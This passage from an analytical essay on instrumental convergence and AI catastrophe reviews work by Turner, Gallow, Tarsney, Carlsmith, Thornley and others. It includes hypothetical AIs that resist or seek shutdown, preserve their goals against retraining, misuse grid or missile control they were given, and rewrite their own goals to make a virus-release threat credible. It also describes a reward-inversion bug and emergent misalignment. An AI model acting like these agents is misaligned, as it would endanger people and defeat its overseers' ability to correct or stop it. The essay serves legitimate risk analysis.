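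Turner himself now considers it a serious misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal. In his view, reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network, and what goals the resulting system has is a separate question. The theorem compares policies that are optimal for different reward functions, so if he is right, it doesn't describe the agents that training produces. He had already cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal and that the theorem doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

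Even if the theorem applied to real systems, it wouldn't show that agents that keep their options open would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims, which he calls goal realization, goal pursuit and catastrophic goal pursuit, and only the last involves agents going far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better able to achieve whatever goals it has, which might include saving the whales. Avoiding shutdown would help an AI that already intended to disempower humanity, but it wouldn't give an AI that intention.

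People who defend catastrophic goal pursuit without a theorem usually argue that training will give AIs the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this happens to some degree. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, and the argument requires AIs that hardly care about human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs their concern. Thorstad doubts that training will go that badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence of how it would act, because an AI could give the same answer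 whether or not it cared about those reasons.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much we can predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we know that she is rational but not what she wants. He represents her desires by assigning a random number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. So, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. When she has three or more options, some can still have an advantage over others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

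Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option is certain to produce a particular world, while another could produce any of four worlds with equal probability. The value of the certain option is a single random number. The value of the uncertain option is an average of four random numbers, which varies only half as much if they come from a normal distribution. The certain option is therefore more likely to have an extreme value, so it is more often the best option on the menu, and also more often the worst. Nothing on Bostrom's list corresponds to this bias. If anything, it counts against self-improvement, because Sia can't easily foresee what she would choose after becoming cleverer.

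She is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that she will soon choose between *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires now, she will later choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she prefers. Keeping her desires therefore gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. If the values of all three outcomes have the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times in three.

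Finally, Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. The same reasoning sent the other agent through the right door.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He argues that even a preference for more choices isn't a preference for staying alive. In one of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with a round of roulette, so if she picks a plan at the beginning and sticks to it, she will probably play. But the case depends on the safe option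 leaving her no further decisions. In most real situations, an agent that stays alive has more decisions to make than one that dies.

One reply to Gallow is that his models contain no actions like the missing items on Bostrom's list. Better technology is useful because it makes later actions more effective, and no action in his cases does that. In an invented example, an agent has ten turns to set a dial and can move it by up to one notch per turn, or it can spend the first turn building a tool that lets it move the dial by up to ten notches on each later turn. It can reach 21 positions without the tool and 181 with it. If its favourite position is equally likely to be any of the 181, it needs the tool in 88% of cases.

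This is compatible with Sia being equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. A particular plan that builds the tool and stops at notch 50 has no advantage over a particular plan that stops at notch 5 without it. But far more of the positions an agent might want require building the tool first than don't, so we can predict its first move but not where it will stop. The prediction relies on a fact about the world, namely what the tool does. If building it were risky, Sia's preference for leaving less to chance would count against building it, and Gallow's results don't establish which bias would be stronger.

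Gallow's way of choosing random desires is also open to question. We would expect an agent to value two very similar worlds, such as one with 1,000 paperclips and one with 1,001, about equally, but his method assigns them unrelated values. Real goals probably have more structure than this, which could make some subgoals more or less convergent than they are for Sia.

He also shows that if Sia can care about which option she takes as well as where it leads, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of taking any particular one of *n* options. With four options, that is at least one in eight, so if one of them were a dangerous plan outside the list, we couldn't dismiss it merely because few subgoals favoured it. With 20 options, however, the guaranteed minimum is less than one in 500,000. The result shows that random desires don't rule out such plans, but it gives us little reason to expect them.

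### An objection about timing

Desire preservation is the only entry on Bostrom's list for which Gallow finds support, and Bostrom himself notes several exceptions to it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, but not to preserve those goals. An agent that stops making paperclips because it has given up that goal isn't neglecting any goal it still has. There may be no moment at which it both has the goal and fails to pursue it.

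The objection works best against the idea that an agent could never rationally just stop caring about something, and is less convincing when the agent can see the change coming. Sia still has her old desires when she decides whether to change them, and the change often leads to a worse outcome by those desires. Similarly, if an AI learns on Monday that its developers will retrain it on Tuesday, resisting them on Monday is a means to a goal it still has. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the AI would make no instrumental mistake by giving up that goal before Tuesday. We would then need some other reason to expect it to keep the goal, such as a fact about how trained systems behave.

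### Options that power cannot rank

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's situation or its goals. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it could do everything there that it could do in the other, and something else as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If that situation extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even take some risk to get there.

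Several items on the list follow from this, with some idealisation. A dead agent has no further influence, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival can only add to its range. Free information, whether from new evidence or from better reasoning about old evidence, can't reduce the range, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power extend the range if they help with every goal, although Tarsney thinks this link is more tenuous. Goal preservation doesn't follow, because he assumes that agents are certain their goals will never change.

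Nearly every real action gives up some possibilities to gain others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. In a choice like the one his proof uses, there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent pick a favourite, which then has a 25% chance, while each of the others has about 8%.

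An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome will choose the option that rules that outcome out, while an agent that cares about only one wonderful outcome will choose the option that gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. We can't say which option most agents would choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. This makes it hard to replace the whole list with the single entry "seek power", because we would need to compare a plan with its alternatives to check whether it counts as seeking power, and some of those comparisons have no answer.

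The problem matters less if an AI could gain almost total control. Whatever an agent's goals are, being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is better than almost any other position, and most agents would give up a lot to get it. In a crowded world where nobody could come close to such control, convergence might be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would do. Power also doesn't always leave someone else worse off. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each has absolute power over it, because any one of them could get any toppings just by asking.

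The table shows which entries on the standard list each piece of work supports.

| Entry | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | only with a special rule | yes, if shutdown is a dead end | no | yes, with idealisation |
| Goal preservation | goals are fixed | goals are fixed | yes, in many decisions | goals are fixed |
| Self-improvement | technology, as a resource | no separate result | no | yes, as a source of information |
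| Resource acquisition | yes | conjecture only | no | yes, with idealisation |
| Deception | no | no | no | no |

Rational choice alone therefore doesn't yield the list. The derivations that come closest add facts about the world, for example that shutdown is permanent or that tools make later actions more effective. Most of these facts are hard to dispute, so the list remains plausible despite the gaps in the proofs. But nobody has shown that these are the only relevant facts, and others might add entries to the list.

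### What doubts about convergence do to coverage

If the critics are right that most agents wouldn't pursue the items on the list, or wouldn't pursue them very far, we should be less confident that an unknown AI would gather resources or resist shutdown. It doesn't follow that any dangerous plan falls outside the list. The agents in Gallow's counterexamples to convergence are mostly harmless. For example, Sia might want only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, in which case gathering resources would delay her. Or she might want only to end her own existence, and be able to do so immediately.

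In the earlier invented example, 900 of 1,000 possible AIs gain resources. Of those 900, 300 are dangerous, as are 60 of the other 100. If the 600 harmless AIs that gained resources did not do so, the share of AIs gaining resources would fall from 90% to 30%, and gaining resources would no longer be convergent even by the lower threshold of one half. But the category would still cover 300 of the 360 dangerous plans.

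Thorstad's doubts have a different effect, because he questions whether AIs would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Suppose he is right about 200 of the 300 dangerous AIs that gain resources in the original example, and those 200 still gain some resources but stop well short of harming anyone. That leaves 160 dangerous AIs, 60 of which are outside the category. The overall danger is much lower, but the category now misses 37.5% of it instead of about 17%, because the same 60 AIs make up a larger share of a smaller total. So someone who finds Thorstad convincing should worry less about AI overall, but should expect proportionally more of the remaining danger to come from plans that the list misses, if there are any.

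## The claim that AI catastrophes come from seeking power

Most entries on the standard list are ways of getting or keeping power, which is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If AI catastrophes always came from seeking power, the list would leave out very little, and people could watch an unknown AI for one thing instead of five. Turner came close to this claim in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, posted on the forum LessWrong under his username (TurnTrout, 2020). He proposed that if an AI's goal is unaligned, meaning at odds with what people want, the best policy for achieving it tends to be catastrophic because the goal gives the AI incentives to seek power.

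Many people who worry about AI worry that it will seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, starting with what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. But even if power-seeking is a likely route to catastrophe, it may not be the only one, or even the main one.

### Control and the reasons for taking it

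Turner defines catastrophes in terms of attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present position. A catastrophe destroys people's ability to get what they want. Some events are catastrophic only for agents with peculiar goals. An agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe would lose everything the first time someone tied one. Other events, such as an asteroid strike, leave nearly every agent less able to achieve its goals. Turner thinks most human catastrophes are of this second kind, because people care about many things and can usually build a better future if they still have energy, time and skill.

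He derives the conjecture from two premises:

- While humans still control the future, they can still get much of what they want in the long run, so no catastrophe has happened.
- Realistically, an AI has reason to take control from humans only in order to gain power for its own goal.

The premise about control is nearly true by definition, given what Turner means by a catastrophe. But suppose an AI released a disease that killed three billion people, and the survivors then switched it off and rebuilt their governments. Humanity would still control its future, so this wouldn't be a catastrophe in Turner's sense. Anyone who counts mass death as a catastrophe in itself would call it one, but the conjecture doesn't cover such cases.

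Turner's definition does have an advantage over simply defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must be going extinct too early. Turner's definition, which is based on what people could still have achieved, accounts for this because an early extinction destroys far more opportunities than a late one.

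Two commenters on Turner's post raised other problems with the premise. Andrew Jacob Sauer thought Turner's definition had more to do with who is in control than with how bad the result is, and that humans would lose control even to a friendly AI. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want leaves their ability to get it intact. So people can keep control, in Turner's sense, without making every decision themselves. Martín Soto questioned whether people who keep their power can always make up for the past. Turner finds it unrealistic that a single past event could partly ruin the whole universe for us, but Soto thought enough extreme suffering might outweigh any good people could do later. If Soto is right, people could suffer a catastrophe and still control the future.

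Turner is fairly sure of the premise about why an AI would take control. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, which have identical reward functions and each want as much power as possible for themselves. Most things Ogre might do require resources, and Giant is using some of them, so Ogre gains by taking power from Giant. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but they compete with people for resources, so they have a similar reason to take power from people.

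This shows that wanting power can be a reason to take control from humans, but not that it is the only realistic reason. An AI whose goal is to keep every human physically safe might confine them all, because people's control over their own cars, weapons and diets conflicts with that goal. It would probably need to gain power first, but its motive for confining people would be to keep them safe, not to gain power.

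The premises also leave a gap between them, because humans can lose control of the future without anyone taking it from them. Turner quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who expects that most of the alignment problem is keeping the long-term balance of power in humans' favour. She treats whether anyone will be able to use the resources of space as a separate question, since damage as bad as a severe nuclear winter might leave neither humans nor AIs able to do so. An AI could cause such a winter without trying to take anything from anyone.

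### Cases that Turner sets aside

Turner conjectures that when a catastrophic policy is optimal for an agent, the reason is usually power, but he names several exceptions. If an AI's goal includes harming people, its best policy is catastrophic, but not because of power-seeking. He also considers only a single capable AI, and leaves out the wider effects of many people deploying such systems, which he thinks are important. A third exception is an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Turner accepts that this could happen, but an AI that blunders into a war that is bad for its own goal isn't following an optimal policy, so the conjecture doesn't apply to it.

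Turner gives an example of an unaligned goal that causes no catastrophe, one for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy. A reader with the username Pattern replied that this depends on the AI's job. If a system that protects the Earth from asteroids acquired that goal, it could let an asteroid through without seeking power or taking control from anyone, simply by no longer using the power that people relied on it to use.

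### People teleported to the moon

The conjecture's wording is also weaker than it looks. Joe Collman, another commenter on Turner's post, compared it to the sentence "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen." This is true, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to survive if they had oxygen. Lack of oxygen just happens to kill them before lack of air pressure does.

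Similarly, even if unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because of power-seeking, many might still cause them without it. In the earlier invented example, 300 of the 360 dangerous plans gained resources, so someone could fairly say that dangerous AIs tend to be dangerous because they gain resources. The other 60 plans would still be dangerous. If people prevented the AIs with those 300 plans from gaining resources, some of them might find another harmful plan.

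Turner meant the stronger claim that, for goals that aren't evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the cause. Collman suggested making this the official wording. He worried that readers would accept the weaker claim and then draw conclusions that only the stronger one supports. For example, they might conclude that an AI would be safe if its developers penalized it for gaining power.

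The stronger claim supports that conclusion only if it is true of AIs with such a penalty as well as those without one. "People on the moon die only of lack of oxygen" might be true of everyone who arrives without equipment, but the first person to bring an oxygen tank could die of something else. Similarly, a penalty changes which plan is best for the AI, so even if every AI without the penalty would cause a catastrophe by seeking power, an AI with the penalty might switch to a plan that uses only what it already has.

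### Carlsmith's reason for concentrating on power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also centres his argument on power, but he relies less on why AIs would cause harm than on whether people could stop them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he argues in six steps that AIs could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability at roughly 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

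Carlsmith thinks losing control of an AI that seeks power would be much more dangerous than an ordinary malfunction, because the AI would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to contain it and might be better at planning than they are. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Carlsmith gives an example of harmful misalignment without power-seeking. An AI runs an electrical grid, and its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This may be quite harmful, but Carlsmith doesn't think it threatens humanity's future. The AI hasn't tried to gain power, for instance by hacking into more computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or to keep the power it has, for instance by resisting people who want to take it off the grid.

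Carlsmith argues that harm from an AI that doesn't seek power should stay limited, because the AI can do only as much damage as its existing power allows and won't fight back when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone.

Carlsmith's position is more modest than Turner's. He calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, but says there are many other ways to worry about AI. He remarks in a footnote that it isn't clear why catastrophic behaviour would imply power-seeking. He treats the connection between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a sophisticated grid AI that still favours town A but never considers plans for gaining power. He would consider this great news if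 it were easy to achieve, but he suspects it would be delicate. Such an AI would still follow its bad objective, though, and the harm it did would depend on what it controlled.

In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI with some incentive to seek power will do so only if it prefers its best attempt at gaining power to its best alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with a roughly even chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants money that she could spend only as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

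If an AI can already achieve its goal with what it has, it has little reason to seek more. So giving an AI a great deal of power might make it less likely to seek power, but it could still do enormous harm with the power people had given it.

### An AI that already runs the grid

Suppose a government puts an AI in charge of the country's power grid and gives it the goal of reducing the grid's emissions as far as possible this winter. Power stations that aren't running have no emissions, so the AI shuts them all down. Engineers need weeks to restart the grid, and by then many thousands of people have died from cold and lack of clean water. The AI wasn't trying to kill anyone, and it didn't hack into anything, copy itself or obstruct the engineers.

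Carlsmith's two reasons for expecting limited harm give little reassurance here. An AI that supplies two towns can do little damage with its existing power, but one that supplies a whole country or controls a nuclear arsenal can do a lot. The AI's willingness to accept correction helps only if people can correct it before the damage is done. In his later essay, Carlsmith describes situations of "global vulnerability", in which humans stay in charge only because AIs choose not to seek power or because people successfully restrict their options. Handing over enough control could make people similarly vulnerable, even if the AIs never sought more.

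Someone who accepts Turner's conjecture could reply that the AI's plan isn't a very good way to achieve its goal. Engineers will restart the grid and probably replace the AI, so an AI that cared about emissions over the next century would do better to prevent anyone from ever turning the power back on. That would involve resisting people, which is a form of power-seeking. This is a good reply about AIs with long-term goals, but the AI in the example cares only about emissions this winter.

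Carlsmith himself lists a long enough time horizon as a condition for power-seeking. An AI that has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to hack into more computers, however useful they would be. But ten minutes is enough time to shut down a power grid. Giving AIs only short-term goals could remove much of their reason to seek power but do much less to stop them from misusing power they already have.

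Turner could also say that a blackout in one country wouldn't be a catastrophe in his sense, because humanity would recover. He would be right, but this reply weakens as the AI's responsibilities grow. If similar systems ran every grid in the world and all made the same choice, humanity might not recover.

### What counts as power

Whether the grid AI is a counterexample depends on what "power" means. In the widest sense, an AI has power if it is able to cause the outcome. The grid AI had this power, as does any AI that causes a catastrophe, so the claim that all AI catastrophes involve power would be true by definition. The claim would also be no help in predicting catastrophes, because an AI that ran the grid perfectly for twenty years would have had the same ability.

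Power-seeking could instead mean gaining more power than the AI held before. In this sense, an AI that takes over a data centre seeks power, but the grid AI doesn't, because it ends up with less. While the grid was running, the AI could keep it on or shut it down later, but after the blackout it could only wait for the engineers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares what an agent could still bring about from each position, and by that measure shutting down the grid was roughly the less powerful option. This definition makes Turner's claim informative because the claim could be false, and the blackout would be a counterexample. It would still be one if power-seeking also included Carlsmith's other kind, keeping the power one has, since the grid AI made no effort to do that either.

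The remaining possibility is to measure an AI's power relative to that of humans. An AI can gain relative power by making people weaker, even if it acquires nothing itself. Agents sometimes have good reason to weaken others. Carlsmith recounts how OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world that contained ramps. The hiders had no obvious use for them, but the seekers could use them to get into the hiders' room, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

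It is less clear who gains from the blackout. People lose heating, hospitals and communications but keep their vehicles and backup generators, while the AI may lose the data centre it runs on, and there is no obvious way to compare these losses. Even if the AI gains relative to people, that isn't why it shut down the grid.

Measuring an AI's power relative to humans can also make the claim circular. If a catastrophe means that humans lose the ability to get what they want, then any catastrophe that leaves the AI's abilities intact increases its relative power. The claim could then fail only if the AI lost as much as people did, for example by setting off a weapon that destroyed everyone and itself.

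The table shows how each meaning applies to three AIs.

| Meaning of power | AI takes over a data centre | AI shuts down the grid it runs | AI runs the grid well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause a disaster | yes | yes | yes |
| More than it had before | yes | no | no |
| More relative to humans | yes | depends on who loses more | no |

### Broad categories and useful ones

Arbital's point about pickaxes, that claims about very general categories are safer than claims about narrow ones, helps explain why people are tempted to define power broadly. A broader definition also makes it safer to claim that seeking power covers every dangerous plan, because fewer plans could be counterexamples. But once the definition includes every plan, the claim no longer distinguishes a dangerous AI from a harmless one.

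A category can be fairly broad and still be informative. In an Arbital example, a visitor to a distant planet finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know what it is for but can guess that intelligent beings built it, because pipes and cables are useful for many purposes and natural processes are very unlikely to produce them. The broader category "things made of matter" also includes everything the builders made, but finding something made of matter is no evidence of builders.

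To see what people gain and lose by choosing a broader warning sign, suppose that 10,000 AI systems each control something important and 100 of them will cause serious harm.

| Warning sign | Dangerous systems that show it | Harmless systems that show it | Chance that a system showing it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is able to cause serious harm | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1% |
| Gains more power than people gave it | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
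| Breaks into other computers | 30 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 75% |

Checking for ability flags every system, dangerous or harmless, so it can't distinguish between them. Checking for break-ins gives few false alarms but misses 70 dangerous systems. Checking for gains in power is a reasonable compromise, although most of the alarms are still false. Some of these false alarms might come from systems like one Carlsmith mentions in a footnote, a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what people tell it.

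A defender of the widest definition can reply that people don't have to predict what an AI will do to prepare for it. If they know that an AI can shut down the grid, they can divide the grid among several systems or install switches that only humans can operate. Carlsmith calls this option control, which shapes what an AI can do, and contrasts it with motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants. He points out that societies use both against crime by making crimes hard to get away with and teaching children that crime is wrong.

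For this work, people need to know which of an AI's abilities are dangerous, not only that it has power. For example, they have to know that a long winter blackout can kill, and which controls could cause one. They also have to track power that nobody sought. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include an AI that makes humans more reliant on it, so they would cover an AI that schemed to gain control of the grid. But if the government chose the AI because it was cheap and dependable, a team watching for power-seeking would have had nothing to report before the blackout.

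## Harmful plans that the listed subgoals do not explain

The grid AI caused a disaster with power that people had handed to it, so its plan didn't require any of the standard subgoals. How often that could happen depends on what people put AIs in charge of. The list also doesn't explain the motive of an AI that values harm for its own sake, even if that AI pursues every listed subgoal. An AI that doesn't need to survive, or has good reason to change its goals, may lack a listed subgoal or have the opposite one. Some harm may not be part of any AI's strategy.

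### Goals that value harm

Suppose an AI wants people to suffer. As with the AI that wanted fewer people, the list doesn't explain the harm, because the AI wants the harm for its own sake. Such goals are probably rare among all possible goals, most of which have nothing to do with people. But developers try hard to give AIs goals that concern people's welfare, and reversing the sign of a goal to promote welfare turns it into a goal to do the opposite.

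Researchers have made this mistake on a small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. People compared its outputs, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and the predictions served as the reward. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from natural language. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently while being trained toward the lowest ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They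 suggested giving raters a way to halt the process, something like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

This model wasn't planning anything, and it didn't try to hide what it wrote. An AI that could plan might be harder to catch if it were trained on a reversed signal, although its developers might notice at the first test that it did everything wrong. The episode mainly shows that a small error can reverse a training signal without making it incoherent.

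Researchers have since reversed a reward on purpose. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Further training on 1,000 harmful preferences from one domain also inverted the reward model's preferences in seven other domains. The inversion was more complete than when researchers trained the underlying language model on the same data. In language models, this kind of spread is called emergent misalignment. The result concerns the reward model's scores, and an AI trained on those scores might turn out differently.

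Ordinary mistakes by raters are less worrying. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes flipped preferences as ubiquitous in human feedback. But if raters choose the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, the better answer still wins 80% of comparisons, so the signal gets weaker without changing direction. It reverses only where most of the labels are wrong. The paper treats the chance of a flip as varying between comparisons, so the signal could reverse on some kinds of question. Reversing it on every kind would probably take a common cause, such as a bug.

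If a very capable AI did end up with a reversed goal, the list would still describe much of its behaviour. An AI that wants as much suffering as possible, for as long as possible, has reason to survive, keep its goal and gather resources, just as an AI that makes paperclips does. This is the best defence of the list. The list also explains some of the AI's motives, since the AI would seize power stations for the same reason as any ambitious agent, but it doesn't explain the motive for causing suffering.

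That omission matters because an AI that harms people only as a means will stop when the harm no longer serves its goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent leaves a region alone if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. An AI that values harm for its own sake would spend resources to reach that region.

An AI with a reversed goal would also lack a reason to accept shutdown that many other AIs might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. An AI with one of those goals has a reason to let people switch it off once it learns that its actions would lead to such a catastrophe, and an urgent shutdown request is evidence that they might. If Thorstad is right, goals that value harm make up a larger share of the goals that lead to catastrophe than of goals in general.

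### A single irreversible act

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future and it could do more to achieve that goal by surviving. If either condition fails, the agent may have no reason to survive, and may even have a reason not to.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes this precise with theorems about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. In the simplest case, the agent maximises expected value. Let *P* be the value it expects if someone presses the button, *U* the value it expects if nobody does, and *g* the probability of a press. Then its prospects are worth

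*gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*.

If *U* is larger than *P*, the agent gains by making *g* smaller, so it tries to keep the button from being pressed. If *P* is larger, it gains by making *g* larger, so it tries to get someone to press the button or presses it itself. It leaves the button alone only if the two values are equal or the losses from interfering outweigh the gain. Thornley's results, which he proves from weaker assumptions, support Omohundro's view that many agents would resist shutdown, but they also imply that some would seek it.

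An agent could be dangerous without trying to survive. For example, a government might give an AI control of its nuclear missiles because human officers would respond too slowly to an attack. If the AI's final goal were that no wars take place after this year, it might launch all the missiles before the year ends at the world's largest cities, including the one that houses its own data centre.

The listed subgoals cover neither the AI's motive nor its conduct. The AI doesn't preserve itself, improve itself or gain resources, and after the launch it has no goals left to protect. It doesn't have to lie if nobody asks what it is about to do. It kills people as a means of preventing wars and doesn't value harm for its own sake, but very few goals would call for that means.

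A defender can reply that the plan is careless. Some people would survive and might fight one another, so an AI that wanted to prevent wars would stay around to stop them. It would put copies of itself in bunkers and stockpile fuel, and it would need to hide these preparations. This reply works if preparing is safe, but preparing gives people time to notice. Suppose launching today has a 90% chance of ending war for good. A year of undetected preparation would raise this to 99%, but there is a 20% chance that an officer would discover the preparations and take the missiles away. Waiting then succeeds only about 79% of the time, so the AI launches today.

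The defender can also point out that an AI has to get control of the missiles somehow. If it schemed to get control, the list covers the scheming. The example works only because people gave the AI the missiles, so gaps of this kind arise only where people are willing to let AIs control things that could kill on such a scale.

Training an AI to be indifferent to its own survival wouldn't prevent every harmful plan. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a small grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. The training rewarded agents for choosing at random between short and long games, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They learned to do both almost perfectly. An agent like this wouldn't try to gain extra time, which removes one reason to resist shutdown. But it would still choose the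 best action for its goal within the time it had, and that could be a quick but harmful action, such as launching a missile.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

As a safety measure, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be switched off, and making that goal hard to reach. For example, developers could lock the off button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access to it in exchange for useful work. The AI would do the work unless it had learned to hack. In that case, it would open the safe and switch itself off, and its developers would find out that it had acquired a dangerous skill.

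They also argue that the goal of shutting down gives an AI less reason to go to extremes. Unlike the AI that keeps checking whether it has really made 32 paperclips, an AI that shuts down can't do anything afterwards, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded.

Before it shuts down, though, it may pursue several of the listed subgoals. If it expects only one attempt, it has some reason to disempower the people who might prevent another. If it wants a temporary shutdown, it may set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. It may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without that goal. An AI that can hack might also frighten its operators into switching it off. Conitzer (2026) develops a similar proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and adds that the AI might gain power in order to shut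 itself down, or create other powerful AIs to make sure it was really gone.

In these cases the list covers both motives and conduct fairly well, even though the final goal is the opposite of self-preservation. The AI seeks power for the usual reason, that power helps it achieve its goal. Goldstein and Robinson think it would rarely try to disempower people, because people might stop it and trying to get shut down directly would be more reliable. Operators who saw it trying to take over could also let it shut down. That reply is persuasive as long as the operators are paying attention and can still shut the AI down.

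The list explains less when the AI already has a destructive way to end its existence. Goldstein and Robinson warn in a footnote that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with much of the population. If it believed that it was identical with all its copies, it might try to destroy the whole world to ensure that none survived. Conitzer also warns that the AI could shut itself down by blowing up the world. An off button would normally be easier, but the proposal works by making the button hard to reach, so its designers would need to be sure that the easiest remaining route was harmless. Acquiring a bomb would count as a listed subgoal, but an AI that already had one might not need to pursue any of them.

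An AI can do harm by shutting down even if it uses its shutdown button as intended. Conitzer imagines an AI that can't reach the button for a long time and does a lot of useful work in the meantime. People come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then it works out how to switch itself off. If it ran the world's food deliveries, it could kill huge numbers of people just by stopping. It might also help similar AIs shut down, because on some theories of rational choice, its decision to help them is evidence that they would help it.

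In this case, neither the AI's motive nor its conduct is on the list, and the AI doesn't need to overpower or deceive anyone. A defender could rightly say that the real mistake was to depend on an AI that wanted to stop working. Avoiding that mistake would prevent the disaster, but someone who watched only for the listed subgoals would still miss the danger.

A more technical reply is that it may be hard to build an AI that really wants to be off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one obstacle, which is that an agent can mistake means for ends. If the intended goal is shutdown, steps towards it are valuable because of what they lead to, but an agent that confuses this value with reward will treat each step as rewarding in itself. It may then stay on to keep taking such steps, and self-preservation would return as a goal in its own right. This gives the defender a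 reason to expect fewer AIs that truly seek shutdown, but it doesn't extend the list to cover those that do.

### An AI that gives up its goals

Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals, but he describes four situations in which an agent might change them on purpose:

- Signalling. Others may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that it has suitable goals.
- Other agents' preferences. If others care what goals the agent has, it may have reason to satisfy them, or to frustrate them.
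- Preferences about its own goals. An agent might want to become the sort of agent that acts from compassion, for example.
- Storage costs. If part of a goal is expensive to store and will hardly ever make a difference, the agent may delete it.

He doesn't present any of these as a route to catastrophe, but signalling could become one. In an invented example, an AI runs a network of vaccine laboratories that store dangerous viruses. A rival AI is considering attacking the first AI's data centres. The first AI could threaten to release the viruses if attacked, but the rival wouldn't believe the threat, because releasing them after the attack would achieve nothing. The first AI therefore rewrites its own code so that its final goal is to release the viruses if anyone attacks its data centres, and it lets the rival inspect the new code.

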